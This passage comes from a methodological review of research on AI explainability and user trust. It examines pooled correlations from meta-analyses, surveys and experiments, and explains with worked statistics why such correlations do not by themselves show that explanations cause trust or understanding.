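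Investigators can recover less about what someone was thinking. Dissanayake and colleagues used messages, test runs and edits to reconstruct how each participant had checked the agent's code, and consulted video from the participant's smart glasses when an action was unclear. They could establish that someone had run a test that exposed a defect and then left the code unchanged. But they acknowledge that a pause in the record could mean careful reasoning or none, and measurements of eye movements and heart activity didn't reliably distinguish people who fixed a defect from those who missed it. Records of an agent's conduct have a similar limit. As the comparison of logs with system calls showed, investigators can be more certain about which files an agent opened than about why it opened them.

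## Surveys and pooled correlations between explanation and trust

The studies of agents' action logs often had fewer than 40 participants. Surveys and meta-analyses draw on far more people, and many report a correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. If trust is plotted against explainability, an r of 1 means that all the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 means that they all lie on a falling one, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relation. Most of the available figures concern trust, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires.

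### An average correlation of about 0.2

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies of whether people trust AI systems more when the systems are more explainable. The average correlation was 0.196, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. The interval is well above zero, so the average correlation is very probably positive.

The correlation between explainability and trust is also small. If both measures follow bell curves, about 56 of every 100 people in the upper half for how explainable they find a system will also be in the upper half for how much they trust it, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

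The paper's abstract calls this correlation moderate, while the main text calls it weak. "Weak" is correct on the paper's own scale, where moderate correlations start at 0.3. At 0.3, the figure would be about 60 in 100. Such cutoffs are conventions, but someone who read only the abstract would expect a stronger relation than the studies found.

The average comes from a random-effects model, which lets the true correlation vary between studies. It might vary if, for example, explanations affected trust in a medical system differently from trust in a film recommender. A fixed-effect model would assume that every study estimates the same true correlation and that results differ only by chance.

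Atf and Lewis report two measures of this variation. The first, I², is the share of the variation between studies' results that comes from real differences between the studies rather than from chance. It was 78 per cent. A high I² doesn't mean those differences are large, because even tiny ones produce a high I² if every study is very big. The second, τ² (tau-squared), measures their size as the variance of the true correlations. It was 0.009, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.095.

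From τ² one can calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the true correlation in a new, similar study would probably fall. The average itself has a standard error of about 0.011, so the interval is

0.196 ± 1.96 × √(0.009 + 0.011²) ≈ 0.196 ± 0.187,

or roughly 0.01 to 0.38. The confidence interval describes the average over all the studies, but a designer who adds explanations to one product needs the prediction interval. In that product, explainability and trust might be almost unrelated, or their correlation might be nearly twice the average. A small study's result would vary even more. With 100 participants, sampling error alone would widen the range to about −0.07 to 0.46.

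The paper gives the pooled correlation as 0.196 in one place and 0.194 in another, which makes no practical difference. More seriously, it counts some qualitative studies among those included, despite its rule excluding them. Interviews don't normally produce a correlation coefficient, so it is unclear how many studies the average is based on. Most of the studies concerned systems other than generative AI, so the average may not hold for a chatbot that displays a summary of its reasoning.

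### A wider spread in a second meta-analysis

In the doctoral thesis *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, Yu (2025) pooled 66 results on transparency and trust from 13,268 participants. Transparency here means how apparent an AI system's rules and logic are to the user, including whether the system gives explanations. The average correlation was 0.25, close to that of Atf and Lewis. Yu's search ended in April 2023, before much research on generative AI had appeared.

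Yu also corrected the correlations for measurement error. People's answers to a questionnaire vary for reasons unrelated to trust, and this noise weakens any correlation with them. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which would be 1 without noise. For example, a correlation of 0.25 and a reliability of 0.88 give 0.25 ÷ √0.88, or about 0.27. Across all 66 results, the corrected average was 0.26.

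The true correlations varied about twice as much as in the other meta-analysis, with a standard deviation of 0.20, which gives a 95 per cent range of about −0.13 to 0.65. If they follow a bell curve, the correlation would be negative in roughly one setting in ten, with people trusting the more transparent system less. Lower trust may be appropriate in those settings, because transparency can reveal that a system is unreliable.

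Sixty-one of the 66 results came from experiments, and their corrected average correlation was 0.25. In an experiment with two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation, or perhaps half a point on a five-point trust scale. The other five results came from correlational studies, which measure transparency and trust without changing either. Their average was higher, at 0.47, but with so few studies the difference was not statistically significant.

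In the experiments in Yu's collection, trust had an average corrected correlation of 0.25 with the AI's transparency but only 0.15 with its performance, a category that includes accuracy and usefulness. People's trust may therefore have responded more to what a system disclosed than to how well it worked, which would be a bad sign for calibrated trust. But the comparison depends on how much the researchers varied transparency and performance. Participants might easily notice that one system gives explanations and another doesn't, without noticing that one is right 80 per cent of the time and the other 85 per cent.

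Trust scores don't reliably predict what people do, as one would expect from Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. Yu found an average corrected correlation of 0.26 between trust as an attitude and trusting behaviour, such as following the AI's suggestions, in studies that measured both.

### Students who say they understand ChatGPT

In surveys, people's understanding of AI in general can relate to their trust in a system differently than their opinion of its transparency does. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of whom studied computer science, to rate their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5. The 46 who said they understood how large language models work averaged 3.06, while the 69 who said they didn't, or weren't sure, averaged 3.35.

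This difference corresponds to a correlation of about −0.16, and the evidence for it is borderline. The researchers' test, which compares the order of the ratings, gave p = .049. An ordinary comparison of the two averages, calculated from the paper's figures, gives p ≈ .09. Understanding still predicted lower trust after the researchers controlled for familiarity with language models and how often students used ChatGPT, but the result was only just significant (p = .044). Trust was more clearly related to frequency of use. Frequent users averaged 3.43 and infrequent users 2.85.

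Bouyzourn and Birch conclude that technical insight makes people more cautious, but their survey recorded only students' self-reported understanding. Computer science students, who presumably know more about the technology on average, trusted ChatGPT slightly more than other students (3.29 versus 3.11), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The survey also asked students to rate ChatGPT's transparency, and those who rated it as more transparent tended to trust it more. The rank correlation, which uses the order of ratings instead of exact scores, was 0.44. But students who considered ChatGPT transparent also tended to consider it expert and easy to use. Transparency was no longer a statistically significant predictor of trust when the analysis included all seven qualities students had rated.

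Everyone rated the same system, so these ratings differ only because the people giving them differ. Computer science students and frequent users rated ChatGPT as more transparent than others did, but people who said they understood language models rated it about the same as everyone else.

The students adjusted their trust to the task, so it had some specificity in Lee and See's terms. They trusted ChatGPT least for finding sources (2.19 out of 5), at a time when it was known to invent references, and most for summarizing (3.05). The researchers instead emphasize that, of all the tasks, trust in ChatGPT for finding sources correlated most strongly with overall trust (0.31), and they suggest that students mistook fluent answers for accurate ones. That may be true of some students, but the low average for finding sources suggests that most were wary.

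Correlations between group averages can look much stronger than those between individuals. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) assigned 15 people to four kinds of display in a simulated loan office. Average ratings of explainability rose from 2.81 with no explanation to 4.15 with an interactive one, and average trust rose from 2.98 to 4.22. Across the four pairs of averages, the correlation is above 0.99. Averaging removes most of the differences between people, and each average came from about four of them, so this correlation doesn't show that explainability almost completely determines trust. Every participant used both a good model and a deliberately flawed one, so higher trust was not always deserved.

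### Feeling able to predict a system

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a six-item questionnaire to measure how well people feel they can predict a system. People rate their agreement with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" on a scale from 1 to 7.

To compare this feeling with tested understanding, the researchers had 200 people study a simple program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It adds up scores for individual words, so it makes systematic mistakes, such as labelling "Average food at best" as positive. Participants saw 20 of its classifications, half of them wrong, and then predicted how it would classify new sentences.

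The correlation between perceived predictability and correct predictions was 0.05, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.19. In this experiment, people's confidence that they could predict the program was almost unrelated to whether they predicted it correctly.

Schuff and colleagues also report that perceived predictability predicts correctness in a statistical model that accounts for trust and other factors, which seems to contradict this. People who trusted the program more also felt more able to predict it (r = 0.56), but in the model higher trust went with less accurate predictions. Among people with the same level of trust, those who felt more able to predict the program predicted it slightly more accurately. Across all participants, these two tendencies roughly cancelled out.

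A plausible explanation for the link between trust and poor predictions is that people who trusted the program missed its mistakes, which made up half the examples, and so expected it to classify new sentences correctly.

The display and the program's behaviour affected different measures. Some participants saw the importance of each word as a heat map and others as a bar chart, with the same information in both. People felt more able to predict the program with the heat map, but they were not detectably better at it. Trust was lower with the heat map than with the bar chart or no explanation. Other participants saw a version of the program with random noise added to its word scores. The noise made their predictions worse but didn't make them feel less able to predict the program.

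Unfaithful explanations can't account for these results, because the researchers deliberately used a program whose displayed word scores determine its output. They suggest that people relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive and mistook it for knowledge of the program. In an earlier experiment with coloured shapes and arbitrary labels, where participants had no such intuitions, perceived predictability did change with the system's actual predictability.

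Participants in the review experiment also rated the program's transparency directly, using two items from an older questionnaire. These ratings correlated with trust at 0.32, compared with 0.35 for ratings of understandability and 0.45 for predictability. The older questionnaire as a whole correlated with trust at 0.42 in this experiment, and at between 0.55 and 0.84 in three earlier samples that Schuff and colleagues cite. These figures are hard to compare with the pooled average of 0.2, partly because people who rate a program and their trust in it in one sitting may give similar answers out of mood or habit.

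### Trust and task performance

Yu found an average correlation of −0.37 between trust and task performance, which is the pooled figure closest to error detection. People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse. The average comes from only four results in two articles. In one, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's experiment on the ingredients of meals, people with higher trust relied more on wrong suggestions. In the other, they made more classification errors.

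Whether trust is associated with better or worse performance depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If two users, Dana and Omar, tell right answers from wrong ones equally well but Dana accepts more answers, she will do better than Omar when the AI is usually right and worse when it is usually wrong. Researchers studying many such users would find a positive correlation between trust and performance in the first case and a negative one in the second, even though the users' ability to spot errors is the same in both.

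To test whether observability and error detection are correlated, researchers would need to measure each person's sensitivity (d′) and how observable the system was to that person. They would also need many judgements from each participant, because a score based on eight answers is very noisy. If the true correlation were 0.4, and the measures of observability and sensitivity had reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, researchers would find a correlation of only about 0.4 × √(0.9 × 0.3), or 0.21, so a substantial relation could look weak.

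In the table, "no figure" means that none of these surveys and meta-analyses reported one.

| Outcome | Relation | Measures | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Perceived and tested predictability | Six-item rating; predictions of new outputs | r = 0.05 | Schuff and colleagues |
| Understanding | Observability and tested understanding | – | No figure | – |
| Trust | Explainability and trust | Various, pooled from 90 studies | r = 0.20 | Atf and Lewis |
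| Trust | Transparency and trust | Various, 61 of 66 results from experiments | r = 0.25 | Yu |
| Trust | Rated transparency and trust | Ratings of ChatGPT | Rank correlation = 0.44 | Bouyzourn and Birch |
| Trust | Rated transparency and trust | Ratings of a simple text classifier | r = 0.32 | Schuff and colleagues |
| Trust | Understanding of language models and trust | Students' own reports | r ≈ −0.16, from group averages | Bouyzourn and Birch |
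| Trust | Ability to understand the AI's output and trust | Various, three results | r = 0.50, not statistically significant | Yu |
| Appropriate reliance | Observability and appropriate reliance | – | No figure | – |
| Error detection | Trust and task performance (an indirect measure) | Various, four results from two articles | r = −0.37 | Yu |
| Error detection | Observability and sensitivity to errors | – | No figure | – |

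## What a moderate correlation can and cannot show about causation

Suppose a survey asks users of an AI agent how observable they find it and how much they trust it, and the two ratings correlate at 0.4. This is a moderate correlation by the usual conventions, and close to the one between rated transparency and trust among the Edinburgh students. A clearer display might increase users' trust, but the correlation doesn't establish this, because it could also appear if the display had no effect on trust or even reduced it.

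Squaring the correlation of 0.4 gives the share of variance that the two ratings have in common, which is 16 per cent. If researchers used a straight line to predict each person's trust from their observability rating, the variance of the errors would be 84 per cent of the variance of trust. The typical error would be only 8 per cent smaller than if they had guessed the average for everyone, because √0.84 is about 0.92. If both ratings follow bell curves, about 63 of every 100 people in the upper half for observability would also be in the upper half for trust, compared with 50 if the ratings were unrelated.

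Observability ratings and trust share 16 per cent of their variance. That figure is the same whichever one is used to predict the other, so it would be wrong to read it as the share of trust that observability causes. It also can't be used to predict what would happen if someone changed the display.

### Four causes of the same correlation

The designer interprets the correlation to mean that the display raises trust. If nothing else connects the two ratings, people who find the agent one standard deviation more observable come to trust it 0.4 standard deviations more.

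Trust could also influence how clear users find the log. Someone whose last ten bookings went well may trust the agent and therefore describe its log as clear, perhaps without having read much of it. In that case, improving the log would not increase trust.

The correlation could also come from a confounder, a third factor that influences both measures. Suppose a general liking for AI correlates at 0.63 with both rated observability and trust, and nothing else connects the two. Rated observability and trust will then correlate at 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.40, even though the display doesn't affect trust and trust doesn't affect how people rate the display.

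Researchers could use a questionnaire to measure how much users like AI and adjust for it, but measurement error would make the adjustment incomplete. If the questionnaire's reliability were 0.7, a correlation of about 0.16 between observability and trust would remain, which researchers might mistake for a small effect of the display.

A property of the system can also be a common cause. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) had people label tweets as offensive or inoffensive, first alone and then with help from a classifier. They randomly assigned participants to nine versions of the system, which differed in accuracy and in whether highlighted words explained the label. The table shows average ratings from the three groups that saw no explanation.

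| Classifier's accuracy | Rated understanding | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 2.9 | 2.0 |

All three groups saw the same display, but ratings of both understanding and trust were lower when the classifier was less accurate. The group averages and the spread of answers within each group imply that, if the groups were equally large, the differences in accuracy alone would produce a correlation of about 0.3 between the two ratings. The least accurate classifier always gave the opposite label to the most accurate one, so it was exactly as predictable, yet people rated it as much less predictable (2.1 versus 3.2). They seem to have judged predictability partly by whether the classifier was right.

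Selection can also create a correlation, because a survey of current users leaves out those who have quit. Suppose that among people who try an agent, trust is unrelated to whether they find its display clear. Those who distrust the agent and find the display clear have usually seen a definite fault, so most of them leave. Those who distrust it but can't follow the display have only vague doubts, so they stay. Among the remaining users, those who find the display clear are therefore more likely to trust the agent.

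| | Trust the agent | Distrust the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find the display clear | 100 of 100 stay | 10 of 100 stay |
| Find the display unclear | 100 of 100 stay | 100 of 100 stay |

For two yes-or-no measures, r is the difference between the products of the diagonals, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

r = (100 × 100 − 10 × 100) ÷ √(110 × 200 × 200 × 110) = 9,000 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 0.41.

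A different pattern of departures would reverse the sign. If 90 of the 100 people who found the display unclear and distrusted the agent had left, and everyone else had stayed, the correlation among the remaining users would be −0.41.

Several of these causes may operate together. In a simple model where liking for AI affects both ratings and observability also affects trust,

r = effect of observability on trust + (effect of liking on observability × effect of liking on trust),

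with every effect in standard deviations. An observability effect of 0.15 and liking effects of 0.5 each give 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40. If the liking effects were 0.7 each, the correlation would also be 0.40 with an observability effect of −0.09, meaning that clearer displays slightly reduced trust.

### One questionnaire, two questions

Asking both questions in one questionnaire can inflate the correlation. Some people agree with most statements, some avoid the ends of any scale, and a person in a good mood may give high marks to everything. Suppose these influences account for 20 per cent of the variance in each rating, and people's real opinions account for the other 80 per cent. Suppose also that the real opinions correlate at 0.25. If the influences affect both ratings equally, the measured correlation will be 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.40.

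Researchers can reduce this problem by phrasing some statements negatively, asking the two questions weeks apart, or replacing one rating with a record of what people did. When comparing many agents, they can have one group of users rate each agent's observability and another group rate their trust in it, so that nobody's mood affects both averages.

Unreliable scales add noise, which weakens a correlation, but researchers can't assume that this cancels out the inflation from shared habits. If those habits have already inflated the correlation, the standard correction for unreliability inflates it further.

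### Real effects that leave no correlation

A display can have an effect even when the correlation is near zero, because opposite effects in different groups can cancel out. For example, a detailed log might help experts find errors but give novices false confidence. The table shows how many errors each group finds.

| | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60% | 80% |
| Novices | 40% | 20% |
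| Average, with equal numbers of each | 50% | 50% |

Across all groups combined, having the log is uncorrelated with finding errors, although it changes each group's success rate by 20 percentage points. Researchers would see these changes only if they analysed the groups separately.

r can also be close to zero when an effect rises and then falls, because it measures only straight-line relations. In the RoboLeader experiment, people who saw the agent's reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw less or more information. A straight line through results like these could be almost flat.

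An average effect of zero on trust might even be a sign of success. If an agent is right half the time, an ideal display would raise trust in its right answers and lower trust in its wrong ones by similar amounts. Average trust would stay the same, but people would become much better at deciding which answers to accept.

### Trust and reported errors in moral reasoning

In the experiment by Park and colleagues, where some of the AI's moral reasoning contained planted errors, trust correlated at −0.45 with error detection and at 0.82 with agreement with the verdict. Agreement and error detection correlated at −0.29. The researchers conclude that people's trust mostly reflects whether they agree with the verdict, and describe trust and agreement as "decoupled" from error detection.

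But sensible readers would also produce a negative correlation, because finding an error in the reasoning is a good reason to trust the system less. The correlation would be strongly negative if everyone found every planted error and lowered their trust accordingly, and close to zero if trust really were decoupled from error detection.

Because the researchers planted the errors themselves, their published averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the correlation those errors explain. From sound reasoning through omissions and contradictions to hallucinations, the share of people reporting an error was 15.5, 39.4, 69.0 and 66.3 per cent, and average trust was 3.23, 2.86, 2.33 and 2.22. If the four groups were equally large, the covariance of these averages is about −0.088. The standard deviation is about 0.50 for the yes-or-no answers and, working back from the published confidence intervals,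 about 1.52 for trust. Dividing gives

−0.088 ÷ (0.50 × 1.52) ≈ −0.12.

The researchers also varied the verdict, and repeating the calculation for all eight combinations of error type and verdict gives about −0.25. If they computed r across individual participants, it breaks down roughly as follows.

| Source | Contribution to r |
|---|---|
| Planted errors | −0.12 |
| The verdict, alone or combined with the errors | −0.13 |
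| Everything else, including differences between participants and between scenarios | −0.20 |
| Total | −0.45 |

The part of the correlation that comes from the planted errors fits the idea that people noticed flaws and trusted the system less. The part that comes from the verdict supports the researchers' interpretation, because a verdict people disliked made them report more errors, even in sound reasoning, and also trust the system less. The common cause in this case is the verdict, which the researchers controlled.

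The remaining −0.20 is harder to explain. Some participants may have lowered their trust because they noticed an error that others missed. Others may have distrusted AI from the start and looked harder for faults, or reported faults that weren't there. Question order may have mattered too, because everyone answered the question about errors before the one about trust. Someone who has just reported an error in the reasoning may feel that a high trust rating would be inconsistent.

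Park and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They compare people who found an error with people who missed it, but they note that they did not assign people to these groups. They also say that their findings don't show that agreement reduces attention.

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by analysing sound and flawed texts separately. In sound texts every reported error is a false alarm, so a strong negative correlation there would suggest general suspicion or dislike of the verdict rather than skill in finding errors. They could also measure people's trust in AI before the experiment and randomise the order of the questions. For a more direct test, they could give everyone a flawed text and point out the error to a randomly chosen half. If trust fell in that half, finding an error does reduce trust. If it didn't, the researchers' worry that people trust a system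 regardless of its reasoning would have much better support.

### What randomising a display identifies

Random assignment removes most of these ambiguities about the effect of whatever researchers assign. If chance decides who sees a display, the groups will differ in liking for AI, past experience and mood only by chance, so a reliable difference in trust must come from the display. But the experiment identifies the effect of that particular display, not the effect of understanding, because participants aren't randomly assigned to understand.

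An older experiment shows how one can occur without the other. *The effects of transparency on trust* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2008) compared three versions of a system that recommended works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam based on each user's ratings of other works. One version gave only recommendations. Another added a "why?" link, which listed what a recommended work had in common with works the user had liked. The third showed the system's confidence that the user would be interested.

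People with the "why?" link felt they understood the system better, rating their understanding at 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.4 for people without it. Interviews with 21 participants suggested that people with the link did understand the system better. They also included more of its recommendations in their final choice of six works, but did not report significantly more trust in it. Across all 60 participants, however, those who felt they understood the system better tended to trust it more.

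The correlation and the experiment don't conflict. The link raised perceived understanding by about 0.4 standard deviations. If perceived understanding and trust correlated at 0.4, and the whole correlation came from an effect of understanding on trust, the link should have raised trust by only 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16 standard deviations. With 41 people in the two groups, the experiment had about a one-in-eight chance of detecting an increase of that size. Median trust was slightly higher with the link (4.7 versus 4.2), so the result is consistent with either a small benefit or none.

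The comparison has another weakness. Cramer and colleagues left 22 of their 82 participants out of the statistical analysis. Some had received no recommendations or hadn't noticed them, but the researchers also excluded people who had the "why?" link and never used it. The group without the link had no equivalent exclusion, so the people who remained in the "why?" group may have been more curious or more patient, a selection problem that assigning people to groups should prevent.

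The link also had effects besides increasing understanding. Some people disagreed with the criteria it revealed, which may have offset any gain in trust. Others used it to steer the system. For example, a user who saw that their ratings were producing too much Asian art could rate some of it as less interesting than they found it. Any difference between the groups reflects all of these effects combined.

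Perceived and actual understanding were almost uncorrelated in this experiment (a rank correlation of 0.005), as they were in the later study of the restaurant-review program. But only the 21 interviewed participants were included, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.43 to 0.44. The two measures aren't interchangeable, but they could still be moderately related.

### From understanding to trust

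Mediation analysis tries to estimate how much of a display's effect on trust comes through understanding. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) used it in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, an experiment with 128 people. Participants saw charts meant to explain the predictions of seven AI models about, for example, credit risk and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart both alone and with an explanation written by a language model, and the researchers randomised which came first. After each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

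The researchers estimated four quantities, written here with their conventional letters.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| a: how much the text raised perceived understanding | 0.351 |
| c: how much the text raised trust in total | 0.255 |
| b: extra gain in trust for each extra point gained in understanding | 0.682 |
| c′: gain in trust not accounted for by understanding | 0.016 |

The indirect effect, the part of the gain in trust that comes through understanding, is a × b = 0.351 × 0.682 ≈ 0.239 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.115 to 0.380). This is about 94 per cent of the total gain. Truss and colleagues report as a main finding that explanations lead to trust through perceived understanding.

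The estimates of a and c come from random assignment and are good evidence that the text raised both ratings. The estimate of b is an adjusted correlation between two gains. The researchers didn't control how much anyone's understanding rose, so, as they acknowledge, their result doesn't establish a causal mechanism.

To interpret a × b causally, researchers must assume sequential ignorability, which *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data* (2021) states in two parts. Let D be the display, U a person's understanding, T their trust and X whatever the researchers measured about them beforehand. U(d) is the understanding a person would reach with display d, and T(d′, u) is the trust they would report with display d′ and understanding u. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

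{T(d′, u), U(d)} ⊥ D, given X

T(d′, u) ⊥ U(d), given D = d and X

Randomising the display makes the first part true. The second part is that, among people with the same display and measured background, those who understand more are not already inclined to trust more, or less, for some other reason. *On the Use of Instrumental Variables in Mediation Analysis* (2022) stresses that randomising the treatment doesn't guarantee this. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) adds that no experiment can enforce it, even by randomisation.

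Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, describe two ways in which the second part of the assumption can fail. An unmeasured trait that people bring, such as a readiness to be impressed by technology, may affect both understanding and trust, or the display may change something else that affects both. They also prove that the data contain no information about whether the assumption holds.

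The second kind of failure could produce nearly the same results, as an invented example shows. Suppose the text pleases 35 people in 100 because it is fluent and friendly. Each of them raises their understanding rating by 1 point and their trust rating by 0.7, and nobody else changes either rating. The average gains are 0.35 for understanding and 0.245 for trust. The analysis gives b = 0.7, no remaining direct effect and an indirect effect of 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245, even though understanding had no influence on trust.

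Something like this may have happened with the circuit-board chart, which was one of the two with the largest gains in both ratings. Its text stated that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent in an earlier study. After seeing this figure, a reader could trust the model more and feel better informed without learning anything about how the model worked.

A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain the result. Judging from the published test statistics, the gains in understanding and trust correlated at roughly 0.77. A single hidden factor would have to correlate at about 0.88 with both gains to account for the whole relation, because 0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 0.77. Few personality traits would correlate that strongly with both. But people gave both ratings after seeing the same chart, so the ratings may largely reflect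 one favourable impression.

The direction is also uncertain. If trust and understanding swapped places in the analysis, the same rough figures would give an indirect effect through trust of about 0.22 on perceived understanding, out of a total gain of 0.35. Truss and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier sample of 63 people, with an indirect effect of 0.25. The similar result makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a hidden common cause would reappear in a repeat study with the same ratings, just as a real effect would.

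*Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability* (2011) is an attempt to avoid the assumption by using differences in how strongly a treatment affects people with different backgrounds. In the chart experiment, people who seldom used tools for explaining AI gained more from the text. For each step up the scale of how often people used such tools, the gain in understanding was 0.156 points smaller and the gain in trust was 0.133 points smaller. If experience changed the gain in trust only by changing the gain in understanding, each extra point of understanding would raise trust by about 0.85 points (0.133 ÷ 0.156). But inexperienced people may also be more easily impressed by fluent text, in which case this estimate would be invalid too.

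Even a sound estimate of the causal effect would be about perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues accept that the text may have created only an illusion of understanding, since they didn't test whether anyone could read the charts better. In a stronger experiment, researchers would teach a random half of participants to read the charts, confirm with test questions that the lessons worked, and then measure whether those participants trusted good predictions more and bad ones less. The other half would need an equally long and pleasant lesson that taught nothing about the charts, so that the researchers could separate the effect of understanding from the effect of receiving help.

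### Correlations that come from experiments

Researchers can also express the result of an experiment as a correlation, so an r is not always evidence of a mere association. With two groups of equal size, a standardised difference d (Hedges' g without the small-sample correction) converts to

r = d ÷ √(d² + 4).

A display that raises trust by 0.4 standard deviations therefore gives r = 0.4 ÷ √4.16, or about 0.2. If researchers assigned the display at random, that 0.2 describes a causal effect. An r of 0.4 from a similar experiment would require an effect of about 0.87 standard deviations.

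An r of 0.2 isn't necessarily negligible, even though it corresponds to only 4 per cent of the variance. With a d of 0.4, a randomly chosen person who saw the display would report more trust than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 61 times in 100. r also depends on the share of people who have the display, so if only one person in ten did, the same d would give an r of about 0.12.

In the experiment with tweets, average trust in the most accurate classifier was 3.0 without an explanation and 2.7 with highlights showing the words that actually determined the label. This is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.3 between having the explanation and reporting trust. Because Papenmeier and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, the difference is evidence that the highlights lowered reported trust. But people with the highlights behaved as if they trusted the classifier more.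 They changed a right answer to match the classifier's wrong one in 36 per cent of the possible cases, compared with 6 per cent without highlights. There were few such cases because this classifier was rarely wrong, and the researchers call the behavioural results ambiguous.

It is hard to infer causation from a pooled correlation that doesn't separate experiments from surveys. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* reports a pooled r of about 0.2 and concludes that explainability "contributes to building trust". To be included, studies had to report suitable statistics but did not have to assign explanations at random. Yu's average for experiments alone, 0.25 after correction for measurement error, is better evidence that displays raise reported trust. It still doesn't show that they do so by improving understanding, or that the extra trust is deserved.

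### Ruling out, choosing and predicting

A correlation can rule out a large effect if certain assumptions hold. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds a correlation of 0.10 between observability and trust, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.16. If both scales have a reliability of 0.8, correcting for noise raises the upper limit to 0.16 ÷ 0.8 = 0.20. An effect of 0.5 would then be possible only if something else masked most of it. In the simple model with a common cause, a factor would have to contribute about −0.4 to reduce a correlation of 0.5 to 0.1, for example by raising observability ratings by 0.63 standard deviations and lowering trust by the same amount. Technical expertise might work in this direction, but its influence would have to be very strong. The argument also assumes that the relationship is roughly linear, that the display doesn't help some people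 while harming others, and that selection hasn't distorted the sample.

Correlations can also help researchers decide which experiments to run. If people who open an agent's screenshots find more errors than people who read only its summary, the screenshots may help, or careful people may be more likely to open them. Showing the screenshots to a random half of users would show whether they help. The correlation is a reason to run that experiment before testing a feature that was not correlated with finding errors.

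A correlation may be useful for prediction whatever its cause. Park and colleagues suggest that users' disagreements with a model could help people choose which of its reasoning to check more closely, although they didn't test this. The method would work as long as errors were more common where users disagreed, even if the disagreement didn't cause them. Similarly, a company could use low observability ratings to choose which customers to interview about their doubts. With a correlation of 0.4, it would often be wrong about individuals, but it would find more distrustful customers than it would by choosing at random.

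Such a prediction can fail once the company tries to raise the ratings. If it redesigns the display with, say, green ticks and a friendlier summary, customers may rate the new version as more observable without trusting the agent any more than before. Low ratings would then no longer identify the same customers.
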